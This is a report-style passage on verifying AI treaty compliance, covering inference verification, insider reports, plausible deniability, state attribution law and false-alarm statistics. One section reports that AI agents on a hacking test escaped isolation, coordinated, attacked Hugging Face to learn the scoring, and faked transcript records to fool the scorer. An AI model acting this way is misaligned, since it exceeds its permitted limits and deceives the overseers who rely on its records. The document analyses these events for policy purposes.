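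An AI model can give different answers to the same request because computers round numbers. A computer that keeps only three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. AI chips split long sums into many parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on how many requests they are handling at once. The tiny difference in a sum occasionally changes one word of the answer, and then everything after it.

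One response is to tolerate small differences. Karvonen and colleagues have both sides use the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. More than 98% of the words and word fragments then match, and the verifier judges whether the remaining mismatches are larger than rounding would explain. This reliably revealed, within 300 word fragments, whether a provider had substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model. But if honest providers use different types of chip, the verifier has to tolerate more variation. For one of the models they tested, this made a slight change in the settings hard to distinguish from honest work. *TAO* (2025) similarly accepts results that fall within calculated rounding limits. Any such tolerance leaves some room for results that are slightly wrong on purpose.

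More recent work suggests that verifiers may not need to tolerate much randomness. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of the apparent randomness in inference is predictable. Repeated runs matched exactly when they used the same chip type, software and number of simultaneous requests. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also predicted the exact results of several types of NVIDIA chip using only an ordinary processor. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) did the same for matrix multiplication, the basic operation of both training and inference.

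If developers keep the right records, rounding is largely no longer an excuse for a mismatch in inference. But the accuracy of those records matters more, because a developer who logged the wrong number of simultaneous requests could fail an exact test after doing well enough to pass a tolerant one. Training is harder to check, since reproducing its multiplications is not the same as reproducing a whole run across thousands of chips.

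Random hardware errors, such as a cosmic ray changing a value in memory, are a poor explanation for repeated mismatches. Two studies that Baker and colleagues cite found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of use. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would run for 21.6 million hours in 90 days, so at that rate they would be expected to have less than one error in total. The studies date from 2011 and 2015 and cover only memory, so today's chips may have a higher error rate. But the verifier can easily test this explanation by repeating the calculation, because a random error should disappear.

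### Reports from insiders

Evidence can come from people as well as machines. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant staff to an office the verifier controls, so that nobody could tell which of them had something to report.

Employees' reports can be wrong even when sincere. An engineer may see an unfamiliar training job and not know that another team has declared it. This is more likely in secretive projects, where each employee sees only a small part of the work. Baker and colleagues want the verifier to show employees the declarations that concern their work and ask whether these match what they know. This would catch some mistakes, but an employee's knowledge may be out of date or incomplete.

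People can also invent reports. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that cash rewards could tempt employees to make false allegations against their employer, and suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the claim. That removes most of the financial motive to lie, but an employee with a grudge could still do so. It also means the verifier still needs other evidence, which will often come from the ambiguous measurements described above.

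### Why more data may not settle the matter

A verifier could probably find out why utilisation was 40% if it had the developer's code and logs. It could rerun the declared work if it had the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves). But the developer may be reluctant to share this material because a rival could use it to copy the model, and the accuser may be just as reluctant to reveal its intelligence sources.

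Baker and colleagues would ideally have each compliance test output only a yes or a no, since a single answer can leak almost no sensitive information. But after a "no", neither side may know whether the cause was a forbidden training run, an unrecorded software update or a clerical error. The verifier can ask for more detail, but even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm or some of the training data. An ambiguous result therefore puts pressure on the developer to disclose more, whether or not it has done anything wrong.

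Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. Some AI companies offer not to keep their customers' prompts, and without the prompts nobody can rerun the work. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would add about 0.01% to the cost of running a model, so cost isn't the obstacle. Their suggestions include keeping only a small random sample, deleting it after a few days, or letting large customers hold their own records.

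Researchers have proposed several ways to check sensitive work without exposing it:

- The verifier could rerun samples of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call this a tall order, since each side would have to be confident that the other had not tampered with the building, the chips or the software.
- A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip, could run only code that both sides have approved. NVIDIA already sells chips with a version of this, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state.
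- A separate security processor could sit beside each AI chip and check its activity against the declaration, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. In their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.
- Zero-knowledge proofs are mathematical proofs that a computation is correct which reveal nothing else about it. They offer the strongest guarantee but are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 44 minutes for each word fragment from a small language model. At that speed, proving a 2,000-fragment answer would take two months.

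The sensors tested in 2026 also protect secrets, because they record power or temperature, not the code or the weights. Rahman and Tajdari's method requires hardware that stops the owner from falsifying the readings, and according to Kimpson and colleagues, such hardware does not yet exist. An external power probe avoids that problem, but the tests with real probes covered only one chip at a time.

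Scher and Thiergart concluded that most verification methods would need years of research, and that physical access to data centres could often substitute for them in the meantime. That is probably right, but states would have to give inspectors the most access in the early years, when they have the least reason to trust them. Scher and colleagues accept this in their draft treaty, under which inspectors would start with continuing physical access to the chips while engineers worked on tamper-resistant monitoring that would require fewer inspections. They list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal.

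## How does plausible deniability work?

A party that has cheated can offer the same innocent explanations for a strange reading as a party that has not. Plausible deniability is a party's ability to deny responsibility because nobody can rule out such an explanation. The term comes from espionage. In 1948 the US National Security Council defined covert operations as those planned so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if someone uncovered them. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) reviews the history of such operations and concludes that many of the denials were not plausible. For example, several mainstream American newspapers had written about the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before its failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

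### Who has to believe the denial

Governments kept issuing weak denials because the denials still worked on some people. Cormac and Aldrich distinguish between whether a state's role is apparent and whether the state acknowledges it. The usual definition treats these as the same. They use the term "implausible deniability" for cases where the role is apparent but the state won't admit it.

British officials made a similar distinction in 1964 between "untraceable" and "deniable" operations. Nobody could prove Britain's involvement in an untraceable operation, while a deniable one might leave arguable evidence, as long as ministers thought it politically feasible to deny everything in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain's secret campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen was deniable only in this weaker sense, since President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about it to send the people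 running it a Christmas card.

A rival's intelligence service is often the hardest audience to fool, but the rival may still choose not to challenge the denial. Cormac and Aldrich describe Cold War governments keeping up a shared fiction of secrecy because open acknowledgement would have created pressure to escalate. Journalists are easier to influence. There was ample evidence of Russian military involvement in Ukraine in 2014, but Western news outlets reported Moscow's denials too. At home, a denial can protect a leader by letting them blame subordinates for acting alone. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, gives more weight to domestic politics, arguing that governments use covert action to shape the security narratives of the audiences that give them power.

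Suppose one government intercepts messages showing that a rival's laboratory has exceeded a treaty limit on training. Its leaders may be convinced, but allies asked to join in sanctions will want to see the messages, a court would want to know how the government got them, and the public will hear two governments contradict each other. The accused government only has to persuade enough of the people whose help the accuser needs, not the accuser itself. A denial is therefore most useful when the response depends on many countries acting together.

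Secretly breaking an AI treaty differs from covert action in two ways. Sabotage and assassination have visible results, so only the sponsor is in doubt. A secret training run may produce nothing that outsiders can see, so a violator could deny that it happened. Covert operators also sometimes want the target to notice, as a show of resolve. A government that breaks an AI treaty would usually gain more by going unnoticed, though it might want its rival to suspect that it has a stronger model than it admits.

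### What the accused can deny

The simplest denial is to say that the chips were idle and there was no training run. If the run clearly took place, a government can deny responsibility and blame a private company or a criminal group. This tactic is familiar outside AI. For example, RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, attributes a murder-for-hire plot against an Iranian dissident to Iran's intelligence ministry. US prosecutors charged three people over the plot in January 2024.

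A party can also admit the act but deny intent. The most useful evidence is then what it knew beforehand and how it reacted to earlier warnings. Or it can dispute the rule, as Chinese officials did when they defended distillation as a standard technique.

A government can move from one of these denials to another as the evidence improves. It might first say that nothing happened, then that a company did it, then that the company made a mistake. Each change makes the government look guilty, but an honest government could change its account in the same way if its own officials had first given it bad information. I would be more suspicious of a new explanation that contradicts what the government already knew than of one that replaces an earlier guess.

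### Small acts that add up

A violation is also easier to keep denying when it consists of many small acts. In the earlier example of twenty data centres, each with 300,000 unexplained chip-hours, the seventeenth gap takes the total past the treaty's limit of 5 million. A verifier that accepts "the chips were under repair" at one site after another may never notice that the total has passed the limit.

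The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of experts on international law, addressed such cases in its general articles on when states are responsible for wrongful acts. Article 15 covers a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs with the act that completes the series, and then counts as having lasted since the first one. The seventeenth gap could therefore complete a breach if the treaty caps a state's total undeclared computation, but the total is irrelevant if the treaty caps each site separately.

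Article 15 adds up acts, but the verifier may have only suspicions. Seventeen separate breakdowns in the same month would be very unlikely, but one wrong assumption about how efficiently the chips work could produce all seventeen gaps without any cheating. The verifier therefore has to check whether the gaps share a cause before it treats their number as evidence. To do this it needs a cumulative record, which it would also need for any scheme of limited penalties for repeated unexplained gaps.

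### When a company's act counts as the state's

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Articles 4 to 11 cover attribution. The articles are not a treaty (the UN General Assembly merely "took note" of them in 2001), but they are the usual starting point for lawyers. Applied to a forbidden training run, they would probably work like this:

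| What happened | Article | Is it the state's act? |
|---|---|---|
| A military laboratory carried out the run | 4 | Yes |
| The laboratory's staff did so against orders, but in their official capacity | 7 | Yes |
| A company did so while exercising a governmental power that the law gave it | 5 | Yes |
| A government team on loan to another state did so while exercising that state's authority | 6 | Yes, the borrowing state's |
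| A company did so on the government's instructions, or under its direction or control | 8 | Yes |
| A company with government contracts did so on its own initiative | None | No |
| The government later acknowledged and adopted the company's run as its own | 11 | Yes, to that extent |

Article 9 covers groups that take over official functions when a government has collapsed, and Article 10 covers rebel movements that win power. Neither article is likely to matter here.

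The hard cases fall under Article 8, because lawyers disagree about how much control makes a state responsible. The commission's commentary discusses the contras, rebels whom the United States supported against Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did, because their general dependence on it was not enough. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control" over armed groups, which still required more than paying and equipping them. For state-owned companies, the Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* gives a strict version of the rule, in which the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation.

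An AI company could therefore sell most of its services to a defence ministry, and train its models in a data centre the ministry paid for, without its forbidden training run counting as the ministry's act. An accuser would need evidence that officials requested or directed the run. If the government quietly used the resulting model, that would be suspicious, but it probably wouldn't be the acknowledgement that Article 11 requires.

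The US government's recent dealings with AI companies show how hard it can be to separate a company's actions from its government's. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from public use, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Controlling a release is different from directing a training run, but a rival could still fairly say that a government able to stop a release could have stopped the training run too.

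That is really a complaint about failing to prevent something, and a treaty can make such a failure a breach. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. States can also agree on different attribution rules. Lexology, a legal publication, notes that the International Court of Justice kept to the general rules in the Bosnian Genocide case because no special rule clearly displaced them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has a special rule that makes states responsible for their private companies' activities in space. A similar clause in an AI treaty would leave governments little to gain by hiding behind a contractor. It would also make them answerable for companies they may not be able to watch closely, so some would be in breach because of activities they knew nothing about.

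### When nobody gave the order

All these rules assume that some person or organisation decided to act. In July 2026 a developer's AI agents carried out a serious attack that nobody had ordered.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that autonomous agents were behind it, but not which model they ran on. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI first found evidence that the attackers might be its own agents on 20 July, and it told the public a day later. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* used the phrase "Attribution failed" to sum up the period between the two announcements.

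METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI to find out what the agents had been doing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They were told to attack each test program only through one specified weakness, which was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

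The agents recognised that this was outside their task. Many were following assignments from other agents, one of which sent hundreds of them. OpenAI called the actions "unintended", and the investigation supports that description.

Even if no one ordered the activity, OpenAI may still have been careless. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July another alert led them to evidence that someone had gained administrator access to an internal system. They took the system offline, added protections and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. A coalition of state attorneys general blamed inadequate safeguards and oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition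 Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The case probably makes plausible deniability easier. A government that used AI agents to attack a rival's laboratory could now say that the agents had escaped from a test, and point to a real precedent. There might be no human order for its accusers to intercept, and no employee who knew of one.

Agents can also tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents that explained their tampering were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But the investigators could not rule out subtler fakes, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts.

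On the other hand, few human conspiracies leave such a detailed record. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. An inspector with similar access could see the agents' original instructions. This makes logs very valuable, so a treaty could require developers to keep them and treat their disappearance as a breach in itself. Access would be harder to arrange between rivals. A suspicious foreign government would hardly accept the terms of this investigation, in which OpenAI set the dates covered, agreed with the investigators on a list of seven questions, and could redact non-public information.

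The excuse that no manager knew is also more believable for some violations than for others. The attack on Hugging Face took days, but a large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, and a developer would struggle to convince anyone that no manager had noticed.

Saying "our agents did it" would not necessarily help a state in law either. If the agents belonged to a government laboratory, the natural reading is that they were its equipment and their conduct was the laboratory's own, although the commission did not write its articles with such systems in mind. Article 23 excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the event or if the state had accepted the risk. A laboratory that switches off safeguards to test an agent's hacking ability has arguably done both, and after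 July 2026 it would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseen.

### Responsibility without fault

National laws are less clear. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable under the main US computer-crime statute when an autonomous agent carried out the act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that a 1990 British law may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that then breaks into computers.

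One way to close such gaps is to ignore the developer's state of mind. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making whoever deploys a model liable for its actions as if they had taken them personally. A court would treat OpenAI as if the company itself had hacked Hugging Face. If an offence required intent, the court would ask whether the AI had that intent.

Strict responsibility is attractive for a treaty because the verifier would have to show only whose system it was, and the inspected party would gain nothing by arranging not to know what its agents were doing. It would also be a smaller change than it sounds, since Article 2 does not make intent a general condition of a breach. A treaty would do better to leave out the inquiry into the AI's own intent, which would give the parties a new and very difficult question to dispute.

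An agreement can hold states responsible for accidents without treating accidents as severely as cheating. A state could be required to stop the conduct, repair the damage and explain what happened, whatever its intentions. The other parties could reserve accusations of cheating for cases with evidence of orders, ignored warnings or concealment.

The effect on disclosure is harder to deal with. If penalties fall only on incidents that become known, the developer that looks hardest for problems will be penalized most. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that California, New York and Illinois law arguably did not require OpenAI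 to report the attack. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve more severe actual harm than this attack caused, and the fourth combines several contested conditions, including deception by the model. They add that under a voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

This matters less when someone else would find out anyway. Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI might not have been able to stay silent for long. An incident that never leaves a developer's network has no outside victim to discover it, so a harsh penalty could well lead the developer to keep it secret.

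Mandatory reporting, with lighter consequences for those who report promptly, seems the best compromise. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports. Such reports would help a regulator learn from accidents, but would be little use to a treaty partner that needs to know which state's agents attacked it. Some critics also want compulsory investigations. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called for access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, required by law for sufficiently severe incidents.

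### When the accuser cannot show its proof

Even an accuser with good evidence may be unable to publish it without losing the source. A photograph can reveal what a satellite can detect, and a quotation from a private meeting can expose the person who reported it. If the accuser withholds the evidence and asks others to take its word, the accused can dismiss the charge as politically motivated, and neutral countries will have no good way to tell who is right.

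Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international organisation can ease this problem by keeping secrets. A state might give intelligence to a few trusted officials at an inspection agency, who would compare it with their own data and use it to decide where to look. The agency could then act on what its inspectors found without revealing the tip. Acton (2014) considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control in *International Verification and Intelligence*, despite the risks to both the intelligence services and the organisations that receive their material.

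Carnegie and Carson tested their argument on newly compiled data about intelligence disclosures and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is the more convincing result because it follows directly from the fear of exposure. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to interpret, since many things affect whether a state builds one and researchers can count only those that someone has discovered.

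Governments also have reasons besides protecting sources to keep quiet about violations. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken the rules, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it. In an early presentation of the idea, Carnegie and Carson (2014) predicted that an enforcer will publicise a violation unless publicity is both unlikely to change the violator's behaviour and likely to provoke violations by others. In that case, the enforcer will obscure what it knows.

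The same reasoning could apply to AI. If a government announced that a rival had broken a limit on training, its own developers would have a strong argument for ignoring the limit too. The government might prefer to say nothing or negotiate in private. Outsiders therefore can't take the absence of an accusation as evidence that everyone is complying.

No international AI agency yet exists to receive secret intelligence. If one did, it would have some of the problems Carnegie and Carson describe in the nuclear field. States with good intelligence gain influence over what the agency investigates, and secrecy conflicts with the agency's commitment to openness. In AI, the countries with the best intelligence may also be the leading competitors. A false tip would be especially hard to correct, because the accused cannot point out a mistake in evidence it never sees. The agency could limit the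 damage by using secret intelligence only to decide where to inspect, and by basing any finding of breach on evidence the accused has had a chance to answer.

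## How many alarms will be false?

An inspector weighing an accused party's explanation needs to know how often this kind of alarm is false. That depends on how accurate the instruments are and how common cheating is. When violations are rare, even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose an agreement covers 200 data centres and the verifier checks each one monthly, making 2,400 checks a year. That scale is realistic for an inspection system, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024.

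On average, one check in 1,000 takes place at a site that is violating the agreement. This is the base rate. The check raises an alarm for 80% of violations, and also for 1% of compliant sites. An average year then looks like this:

| | Violating | Complying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1.9 | 24.0 | 25.9 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 2,373.6 | 2,374.1 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2,397.6 | 2,400 |

The verifier gets about 26 alarms, of which 24 are false. The probability that any one alarm is true is 1.9 divided by 25.9, or about 7%.

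Bayes' rule does this calculation for any set of numbers, and it is quickest to use with odds. Before the alarm, the odds of a violation are 1 to 999. An alarm is 80 times as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one (80% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 80, to 80 to 999. That is a probability of about 7%, as before. The probability is still low, even though the alarm is strong evidence, because a violation was so unlikely to begin with.

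The absence of an alarm is also informative. It lowers the probability of a violation from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000.

People often confuse the 1% with the share of alarms that are false, which is 93% in this example. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found researchers using "false alarm rate" for the share of innocent cases that trigger an alarm, the share of alarms that are false, and the share of real attacks that a system misses. Under these definitions, the check in the example has a false-alarm rate of 1%, 93% or 20%, respectively. A treaty's promise of a low false-alarm rate would therefore mean very little unless the treaty defined the term. In this report, it always means the share of checks on compliant parties that raise an alarm.

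The number of false alarms depends on both the false-alarm rate and the number of checks, so a rate means little unless it specifies what counts as one check. The simulated power-monitoring method described earlier raised false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods that had no large training run. A year contains about 105,000 such periods, so an innocent site would set off about 1,050 alarms a year, and 200 sites would set off about 210,000. A sensible verifier would wait for the signal to persist before calling it an alarm.

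### Checking again

The obvious response to a doubtful alarm is to check again by another method. Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first and that its errors are independent. A second alarm then multiplies the odds of a violation by 80 again, to 6,400 to 999, which raises the probability to about 86.5%. If the second check raises no alarm, the probability falls to 1.6%.

Requiring both checks to raise an alarm means missing more violations, because each check catches 80% but both together catch only 64%. If the verifier instead accepted an alarm from either check, it would catch 96% of violations, but it would get about 48 false alarms a year, and only about 5% of all alarms would be true.

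The 86.5% figure also depends heavily on the two checks being independent. Suppose one false alarm in ten comes from a cause that always sets off both checks, such as a wrong assumption about how efficiently the chips work. The probability of a violation after two alarms is then only 37%. A third alarm, from a check with the same weakness, lowers it slightly to 34%, because each check has a 20% chance of missing a real violation but is always set off by the shared fault.

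The IAEA's glossary of nuclear safeguards distinguishes random error, which shrinks when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic error, which stays the same however often they repeat it. For example, ten readings from a badly calibrated scale will agree with one another even though they are all wrong.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for AI that they call "largely independent": security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A faulty power sensor should not affect what an engineer tells an interviewer, but some layers could share errors. Baker and colleagues expect both the network taps and the sensors to need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers could corrupt both layers. Whistleblowers and interviewees may also have heard the same rumour.

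### When nobody agrees on the base rate

The example assumes that everyone knows violations occur in 1 of 1,000 checks. In a new AI agreement nobody would know that, and each government would start from its own opinion of its rival. The same alarms would then lead them to very different conclusions:

| Believed chance of a violation beforehand | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
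| 1 in 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 86.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 39% |

The first alarm would nearly convince a government that already thought there was a 1 in 10 chance its rival was cheating. The rival's ally, which had put the chance at 1 in 10,000, would still think the accusation almost certainly wrong. Each may suspect the other of bad faith, even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

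Experience narrows the disagreement only slowly. In 2019 the IAEA found no indication that any of the 183 states where it applied safeguards had diverted the nuclear material it was checking (*The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019*, 2020). That result doesn't prove that the base rate of violations is tiny. If 1 state in 100 had done something detectable that year, the chance of finding nothing in 183 states would still have been about 16%.

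The record also covers only what the agency could look for. For 106 of those states, the agency's conclusion covered only declared material, not possible secret activities. North Korea, the most obvious suspect, was not among the 183 because the agency could not apply safeguards there. An AI inspectorate could build a similarly spotless record by checking only the states that let it in.

Further evidence should eventually lead the two governments to the same conclusion, provided they agree on how reliable it is. Three independent alarms would make even the sceptical ally 98% confident of a violation. But if the ally believes the check flags 20% of innocent sites, not 1%, each alarm multiplies its odds of a violation by only four, and after three alarms it is still less than 1% confident.

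Rivals have good reason to test the instruments jointly before the agreement takes effect. They may never agree on how honest each side is, but they can run the same monitor on work that both have inspected and count the alarms. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, includes a proof that under certain conditions the observed frequency of false alarms converges on a predictable value. One condition is that normal behaviour stays statistically stable, but AI developers change their hardware and software often, so the parties would have to repeat the tests.

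If a check deters cheating, violations become rarer and a larger share of its alarms will be false. If violations in the original example became ten times rarer, an alarm would be right less than 1% of the time. The check's success might therefore lead inspectors to stop taking its alarms seriously.

### Detection against false alarms

Most checks produce a number, and someone has to decide how large it must be to count as an alarm. In nuclear safeguards, the number is often "material unaccounted for", the difference between the material a plant should have and the material inspectors can find. Measurement errors make this differ from zero even when no material is missing. The standard deviation measures how widely these errors usually spread. According to the IAEA, analysts typically set the limit for an alarm at two or three standard deviations, depending on how many false alarms they will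 accept.

Unexplained chip-hours could work in the same way. Suppose the gap at an honest data centre averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2% of capacity, and a violation adds 6%. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the verifier can choose among these results, again for 2,400 checks and 2.4 violations a year:

| Gap that raises an alarm | Violations detected | Compliant sites flagged | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is true |
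|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 16% | 380 | 0.6% |
| 4% | 84% | 2.3% | 55 | 3.6% |
| 6% | 50% | 0.13% | 3 | 27% |
| 8% | 16% | 0.003% | 0.1 | 83% |

Plotting the second column against the third gives the trade-off curve, which statisticians call the receiver operating characteristic. Changing the limit only moves the verifier along this curve. A limit that makes alarms believable misses most violations, while one that catches nearly all violations overwhelms inspectors with false alarms.

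Only better measurement can both catch more violations and reduce false alarms. If the standard deviation were 1% instead of 2%, a limit of 3% would detect 99.9% of violations and flag only three innocent sites a year. Even then, more than half of the alarms would be false, because there are so few violations.

The bell curve probably understates the number of false alarms in the AI case, because the hardware faults described earlier would make very large innocent gaps more common than the table implies. A verifier should therefore base the limit on gaps observed at honest sites.

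### Alarms in nuclear monitoring

In material accounting, the IAEA generally sets the probability of a false alarm at a small value, such as 1%, to limit the number of false anomalies its inspectors have to investigate. Its common targets for the probability of detection are 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how intensively it wants to check. These targets are the chance that a sample includes at least one falsified item, so the real chance of detection can be lower if the measurement misses the falsification.

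Such targets are partly policy choices. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces the original figures to 1977, when an advisory group proposed them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) attributes to the IAEA a looser target of 90% detection with 5% false positives. At those rates, the 2,400 checks would produce about 120 false alarms and two true ones.

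*Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report prepared to assist the agency, describes safeguards anomalies as "normally" the result of "innocent causes". They can still be slow and expensive to investigate because, as Baker and colleagues note, the agency commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by taking a facility's physical inventory again.

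The monitoring network for nuclear tests faces a far lower base rate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization records earthquakes, mine blasts and other events around the world, and its analysts confirm between 34,000 and 39,000 of them in a typical year. Software then tries to screen out those that are clearly natural or at least not nuclear. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, give the usual results:

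| Result of screening | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Screened out as natural or non-nuclear | 32% |
| Not considered, because below magnitude 3.5 | 35% |
| Not enough data to judge | 19% |
| Considered but not screened out | 14% |

The software removes only the events it identifies as natural or non-nuclear. That leaves about 68% on the list, or roughly 319,000 of the 469,339 events that analysts confirmed between 2012 and 2024. Most of these were too small to consider or had too little data to judge. But roughly 66,000, or about 5,000 a year, were large enough and well enough recorded to assess, and the software still could not rule them out. North Korea conducted the only four known nuclear tests in those years, about one for every 16,000 of these events.

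These 66,000 events are the ones that automated analysis left unexplained. Member states can examine them further, but nobody treats them as accusations. The list can be this long because keeping an earthquake on it harms no one. An AI treaty organisation could likewise keep an internal list of unexplained gaps without publicly calling each one a suspected violation.

The screening is deliberately cautious: the organisation has accepted a longer list in return for a smaller chance of missing a violation. The data centre computes one further score by comparing two kinds of seismic wave, but does not use it. Villagrán and colleagues explain that using it would increase the risk of screening out a real explosion.

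Even so, the automatic system misses many real events. Ali and Alamneh found in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre* that human analysts supply about 17% of the final bulletin by searching the recordings for events the software missed. The great majority of these events are below magnitude 4 and nearly all are harmless, but a small nuclear test could go unnoticed among signals of that size.

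Radioactive particles provide a second kind of evidence, with different sources of error from a seismometer's. The particles can come from a leak at a medical isotope plant, which doesn't shake the ground, but not from an earthquake, which doesn't release the products of nuclear fission. Combining the two kinds of evidence is still hard. According to a report from LLNL, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, the organisation's manual calls for a bulletin that matches seismic events with radioactive detections, but the bulletin was still incomplete as of 2022, largely because of gaps in the methods.

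### How sure to be before acting

A 7% chance of a violation may be enough to justify one response but far too low for another. The right threshold depends on how much harm would come from responding to a false alarm and from failing to respond to a real violation.

Let p be the probability of a violation, given all the evidence. If the verifier acts against an innocent party, the mistake costs C(false). If it fails to act against a guilty one, the mistake costs C(missed). The average cost of acting is therefore (1 − p) × C(false), and the average cost of not acting is p × C(missed). Acting is better when

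p × C(missed) > (1 − p) × C(false),

which rearranges to

p > C(false) / [C(false) + C(missed)].

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits Pauker and Kassirer with introducing it to medicine in 1975. In the version in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), the threshold is 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is what treatment does for a sick patient and harm is what it does to a healthy one.

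C(missed) is only the damage that acting would have prevented, not the total damage from a violation. If a developer has already finished a forbidden model and copied it elsewhere, switching off its chips prevents little damage, so the verifier should be more certain before acting.

The first case is a precautionary pause, in which a data centre switches off its chips while inspectors investigate. At $2 an hour for a leading AI chip, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, a week's pause at a site with 10,000 chips costs about $3.4 million. If the parties value stopping a real violation a week earlier at four times as much, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. In the original example, the probability of a violation after a single alarm is below this threshold, and after two independent alarms it is well above it. Pausing after every alarm would cost innocent developers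 about $80 million a year.

The second case is a military strike on a data centre suspected of housing a forbidden project. A mistaken strike would kill innocent people and might start a war. Suppose this is nine times as bad as failing to strike a guilty site, because sanctions or further inspections would still be possible. The threshold is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, and even two independent alarms fall just below it. Many people would consider nine times far too low. At 99 times, the threshold is 99%, and a small chance of an unnoticed shared fault would rule out a strike.

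A request for clarification is at the other extreme. It takes some staff time and perhaps loses a little goodwill, while failing to ask could let a real violation continue. If missing a real violation is 99 times as bad as asking about a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, so a single alarm is enough. Thresholds in medicine range just as widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

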